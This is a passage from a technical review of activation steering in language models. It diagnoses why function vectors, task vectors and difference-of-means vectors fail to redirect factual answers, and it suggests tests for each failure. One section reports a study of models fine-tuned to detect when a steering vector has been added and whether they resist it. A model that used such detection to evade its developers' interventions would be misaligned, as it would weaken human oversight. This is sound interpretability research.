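| Method | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.90 | Above 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
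| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The failures are more convincing than the successes, because taking the best of up to 2,048 settings on 50 test questions favours the method. Even so, in 24% of cases function vectors never got past half the accuracy that five examples gave. However, eight of the 11 tasks are translation, and translating out of English was hard to induce in many models, so the overall percentages are a poor guide to how well the method works on capitals.

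For capitals, the models differed greatly in how many heads the vector needed. In GPT-J, a vector from 2 of the 448 heads came close to the best accuracy. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had little effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The search also varied the strength, so the vectors built from fewer heads probably weren't weak just because they were short. The default settings use only 2 or 16 heads for models of this size, so a researcher who relied on them would conclude that the method fails for capitals in Mistral. Todd and colleagues did much of their original work on GPT-J, which was a much easier case than Mistral.

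Recovery can also make a weak result look good. In Nadaf's experiments on capitals, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral was right 10% of the time with five examples and 26.5% with steering. Its recovery would be 2.65, the highest of the six models. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B was right 98.2% of the time with steering, but its recovery would be only 0.98. A report should therefore give accuracy alongside recovery.

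Da Silva and colleagues found few patterns that help predict how a new model will respond. On average, function vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which agrees with Nadaf's results for capitals in Llama. Task vectors mostly worked the same or worse after instruction tuning. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the larger models they were tested in (13 billion parameters and up), but function vectors worked especially poorly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The best layer also varied widely, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

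The researchers compared the models' layer counts, head counts, widths, vocabularies, attention types and other design choices, but none of these matched the pattern of failures. They suspect that training data and procedures contribute, but testing this would require training models that differ in only one respect.

### The wrong country or the wrong relation

Most failures in Deng and colleagues' country experiments had the right relation but the wrong country. If the target is Nigeria's capital, for example, "Accra" is this kind of error because it is the capital of Ghana, while "naira" has the right country but the wrong relation.

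When steering from China to Nigeria fails, the wrong capital the model gives can help explain why. "Beijing" suggests that the intervention didn't remove China, perhaps because later layers could still read the name from the prompt. Removing China at more layers, or at the token where the name appears, would test this. "Accra" suggests that the intervention removed China but the Nigeria vector is too weak or too general. To find out which, the experimenter can remove China without adding Nigeria. If the model still answers "Accra", the Nigeria vector contributed little. If "Accra" appears only after adding the Nigeria vector, that vector may represent West Africa more than Nigeria, and subtracting the average vector for neighbouring countries from it should help.

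If the prompt asks for China's currency and the steering is meant to produce Nigeria's capital, an answer of "naira" shows that the country has changed but the relation has not. The experimenter can test the country intervention alone by dropping the relation intervention and asking for China's capital. If the model now answers "Abuja", the country intervention works and the relation intervention needs fixing. If it still answers "naira", the country vector probably contains information about currency, which can happen if the experimenter built it only from questions about money. Building it from questions about several relations should reduce this.

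A scorer can also measure the two parts separately. Let p(c, r) be the probability of the complete answer for country c and relation r. Then

country score = Σ p(Nigeria, r), summed over the relations

relation score = Σ p(c, capital), summed over the countries

For example, suppose the target is Nigeria's capital and the model gives "Abuja" 30%, "naira" 50%, "Accra" 5% and "yuan" 5%. The country score is 80% ("Abuja" plus "naira") and the relation score is 35% ("Abuja" plus "Accra"), so the relation is the weaker part. An ordinary success rate would record only that the top answer was wrong. The scorer should leave out answers that fit more than one country, such as "English".

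### A related word

When steering toward "Abuja" produces "Lagos", the error can reflect the model's own knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, "Lagos" was already the main rival to "Abuja" before any steering. If the model gives the rival almost no probability when asked directly, the steering vector is a more likely cause. The vector may represent the broader topic of Nigerian cities. The Kansas features seemed to be similarly broad when a swap toward Topeka produced Hutchinson.

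A vector can also carry over the format of the prompts it was extracted from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). It covered seven relations, such as antonyms, plurals and word categories, but no facts about countries. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language and English multiple-choice prompts.

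They compared function vectors with what they call concept vectors, which are also sums of attention-head outputs. Instead of the heads with the strongest effect on the answer, a concept vector uses heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. To find these heads, the researchers took every pair of their 1,050 prompts and computed the cosine similarity s between the head's two outputs. The head's score is then

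score = rank correlation between s and m over all pairs

where m is 1 if the two prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't. The two methods chose very different heads. Among the top five from each, there was no overlap in any of the four models.

Function vectors depended more on format than on the relation. In the larger Llama model, vectors from prompts of the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 across different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Multiple-choice prompts that required a written-out word instead of an option letter still formed a separate group, so the difference between formats wasn't only due to the type of answer.

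To test how this affects steering, Opiełka and colleagues mixed two tasks in one prompt. The prompt contained three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, two examples of English words translated into French, and then a new word. Models usually continued with French, and the researchers tried to steer them toward the antonym. When the word was "salty", the larger Llama model assigned a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The next table shows the tokens whose probability each antonym vector raised most, in percentage points.

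| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French fragments are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which can both mean "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts carried the antonym relation, but it also carried over the French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly produced the bracket that comes before an option letter. A scorer that checks for "sweet" would mark both as failures.

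This is only one word, and the researchers had chosen the strength and number of heads using antonyms, but the broader results agree with it. In all four models, concept vectors from different formats affected the output more similarly than function vectors did. Function vectors from Spanish prompts also pushed the two large models toward French almost as much as those from French prompts. They seem to carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language, while the examples in the prompt determine which language appears. The effect was negligible in the two smaller models, so experiments on small models alone would have missed it.

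This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that function vectors lose little accuracy on another template. The results probably differ because Nadaf's templates all led to a written-out answer, and switching to multiple choice or another language is a larger change.

Concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect on prompts without worked examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can't introduce one. They didn't test this on facts, but if it holds there, a concept vector for "capital" would have little effect on the answer to a plain question about China's currency.

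An experimenter can test whether format causes a stray word by building a vector for the same target from source prompts in each of two formats, then applying each vector to the same prompt. If the stray word changes with the format, the source prompts are the cause. If the same word, such as "Lagos", appears both times, the cause is more likely the target features or the model's knowledge.

### Success on some prompts and reversal on others

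A positive average can hide many prompts on which steering does the opposite of what the experimenter wants. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and attitudes, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They built difference-of-means vectors from 250 examples per set, added them at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested them on 500 other examples. For each test prompt i, they computed the change in the log odds of the answer that shows the behaviour:

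Δz(i) = z(i) with steering − z(i) without steering

In Braun and colleagues' results, steering raised the log odds on average but lowered them for about a third of the prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found a similar overall share in 2024, along with large differences between behaviours, some of which they couldn't steer at all.

A share of 50% could come from a vector with strong effects in both directions or from one that does almost nothing. The measure counts any drop in the log odds, however small, and a vector unrelated to the behaviour would lower them for about half the prompts. Comparing the size of the changes with those from random vectors would distinguish these two cases.

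The best explanation for the differences comes from the examples used to build the vector. Let δ(i) be the difference between the two activations for example i, one with the behaviour and one without. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and the agreement among them is

agreement = average over examples of cos(δ(i), v)

Sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. If the differences point in many directions, their average resembles few of them.

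Steering can increase the log odds on average while decreasing them for some prompts. In an invented example, three prompts have the differences (4, 1), (4, 1) and (−2, 1), so the steering vector, their mean, is v = (2, 1). If each prompt's log odds respond only to movement along its own difference, so that Δz(i) = δ(i) · v, the three changes are 9, 9 and −3. The average change is 5, although the log odds fall for the third prompt.

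This average can never be negative under the same assumption, because

(1/N) Σ δ(i) · v = v · v = ‖v‖²

An average gain over the examples used to build the vector is weak evidence that the vector works on most prompts. Raising the strength doesn't help, because at a strength of 2 the changes would be 18, 18 and −6, so the third example would still get worse.

Braun and colleagues found a second predictor in how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. They projected every activation onto the line between the two averages and computed the discriminability index:

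d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

A higher d′ was associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. This is compatible with the poor results of Billa's classifier, because d′ measures separation only along the direction that the experimenter will add, and because Billa compared layers rather than behaviours.

Collecting more examples doesn't necessarily make steering vectors reliable. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same behaviour varied widely from one random sample to the next. With 200 to 500, their cosine similarity exceeded 0.99, but many of these stable vectors were still unreliable. Changing how the examples were presented also made little difference on average, although the seven prompt types produced vectors with similarities as low as 0.07. The first author's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in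 Language Models* (Braun, 2025), covers the same model and sets of questions. It attributes the unreliability to the method itself, because adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction.

These data all concern behaviours, so applying them to facts is an inference. A vector from China to Nigeria might be built from several relations, such as capital and currency. Just before the answer, the difference for capitals may point from "Beijing" to "Abuja" and the difference for currencies from "yuan" to "naira". If these differences have little in common, their average would steer neither question well. The differences should agree more at the token of the country's name, before the model has selected a particular fact. Deng and colleagues avoided some of this problem by keeping only features that appeared for every relation.

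An experimenter can check this before steering by computing the agreement within each relation and across all relations. If agreement is high within relations but low across them, that would favour using a separate vector for each relation or moving the intervention to the country's name. If agreement is low even among questions about capitals, that would suggest that no single vector will work well at that place.

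### Broken text and apparent resistance

Steering at high strength can turn the reply into nonsense. The target answer is then missing, so the model can appear to resist steering if success rate is the only measure. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) encountered this problem in *Steering Awareness* while studying whether models that can detect steering also resist it.

They designed a test of 100 questions, each with a right and a wrong option. Twenty are about capitals, such as "What is the capital of France: Paris or London?" The experimenter adds a vector for the wrong option, London in this case, and counts how often the model still answers correctly. An illustration in the paper shows a trained model still answering "Paris" while an untrained one switches to "London", but the current version reports no accuracy for this test. The paper's published results come from PopQA, an existing set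 of factual questions, and show the opposite.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it represented. Gemma 2 9B then detected 90.8% of the added vectors for concepts not in the training data, and Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5%. The researchers did not train the models to keep answering correctly despite the vector.

For the PopQA test, the researchers paired 150 questions with plausible wrong answers and built a vector for each wrong answer. Like the study's other concept vectors, each is the difference between the model's state for a prompt such as "Tell me about London" and its average state for 152 everyday words. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network, at six strengths from 4 to 32. The table shows the average share of replies that contained the chosen wrong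 answer.

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer toward a wrong answer after training, partly because the original models often became incoherent when steered. At a steering strength of 32, 55% of the original Qwen2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained model stayed fluent and often gave the wrong answer. The low rates of wrong answers before training are therefore not evidence that the models retained the correct facts.

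Reporting a second success rate, for readable replies only, would show how much incoherent replies lower the usual rate. If 55% of replies are incoherent and 20% of all replies contain the target, all of them readable, the usual success rate is 20%. The rate among readable replies is 20/45, or 44%. Both rates are needed, because the second doesn't reflect how often steering ruins the text.

The training may also have weakened the models' knowledge. Gemma had the largest increase in wrong answers, and its score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a general knowledge test and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school maths problems. A model damaged in this way might choose more wrong answers even without steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa acknowledge that fine-tuning can reduce robustness, but all 1,800 PopQA trials per model used steering, so the results can't separate the effect of lost knowledge from the effect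 of steering. Running the same questions at a steering strength of zero would help, as would testing a model with the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The results do show that learning to detect a vector didn't protect these models from it.

When the text breaks down, the experimenter should lower the strength until the replies become readable. If the target then appears, the strength was too high. If the original answer returns and the target never appeared, the vector or the layer is the more likely problem.

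### Matching the symptom to a test

The examples in this table assume that the prompt asks for China's currency and the target is "Abuja".

| Symptom | Example | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | "Yuan" | Missing knowledge, wrong place, too few heads | Ask for Nigeria's capital directly, then patch in the whole state from that run |
| Right relation, wrong country | "Accra" | Nigeria vector too weak or too general | Remove China without adding Nigeria |
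| Right country, wrong relation | "Naira" | Original relation still active | Ask for China's capital and change only the country |
| Related word | "Lagos" | Strong rival, vague target, format of the source prompts | Check the rival without steering, then rebuild the vector from another format |
| Broken text | Repeated tokens | Strength too high, unsuitable layer | Lower the strength and score readable replies separately |
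| Success on some prompts, reversal on others | "Abuja" becomes less likely on some prompts | Examples that point in different directions | Measure agreement within and across relations, and compare with random vectors |
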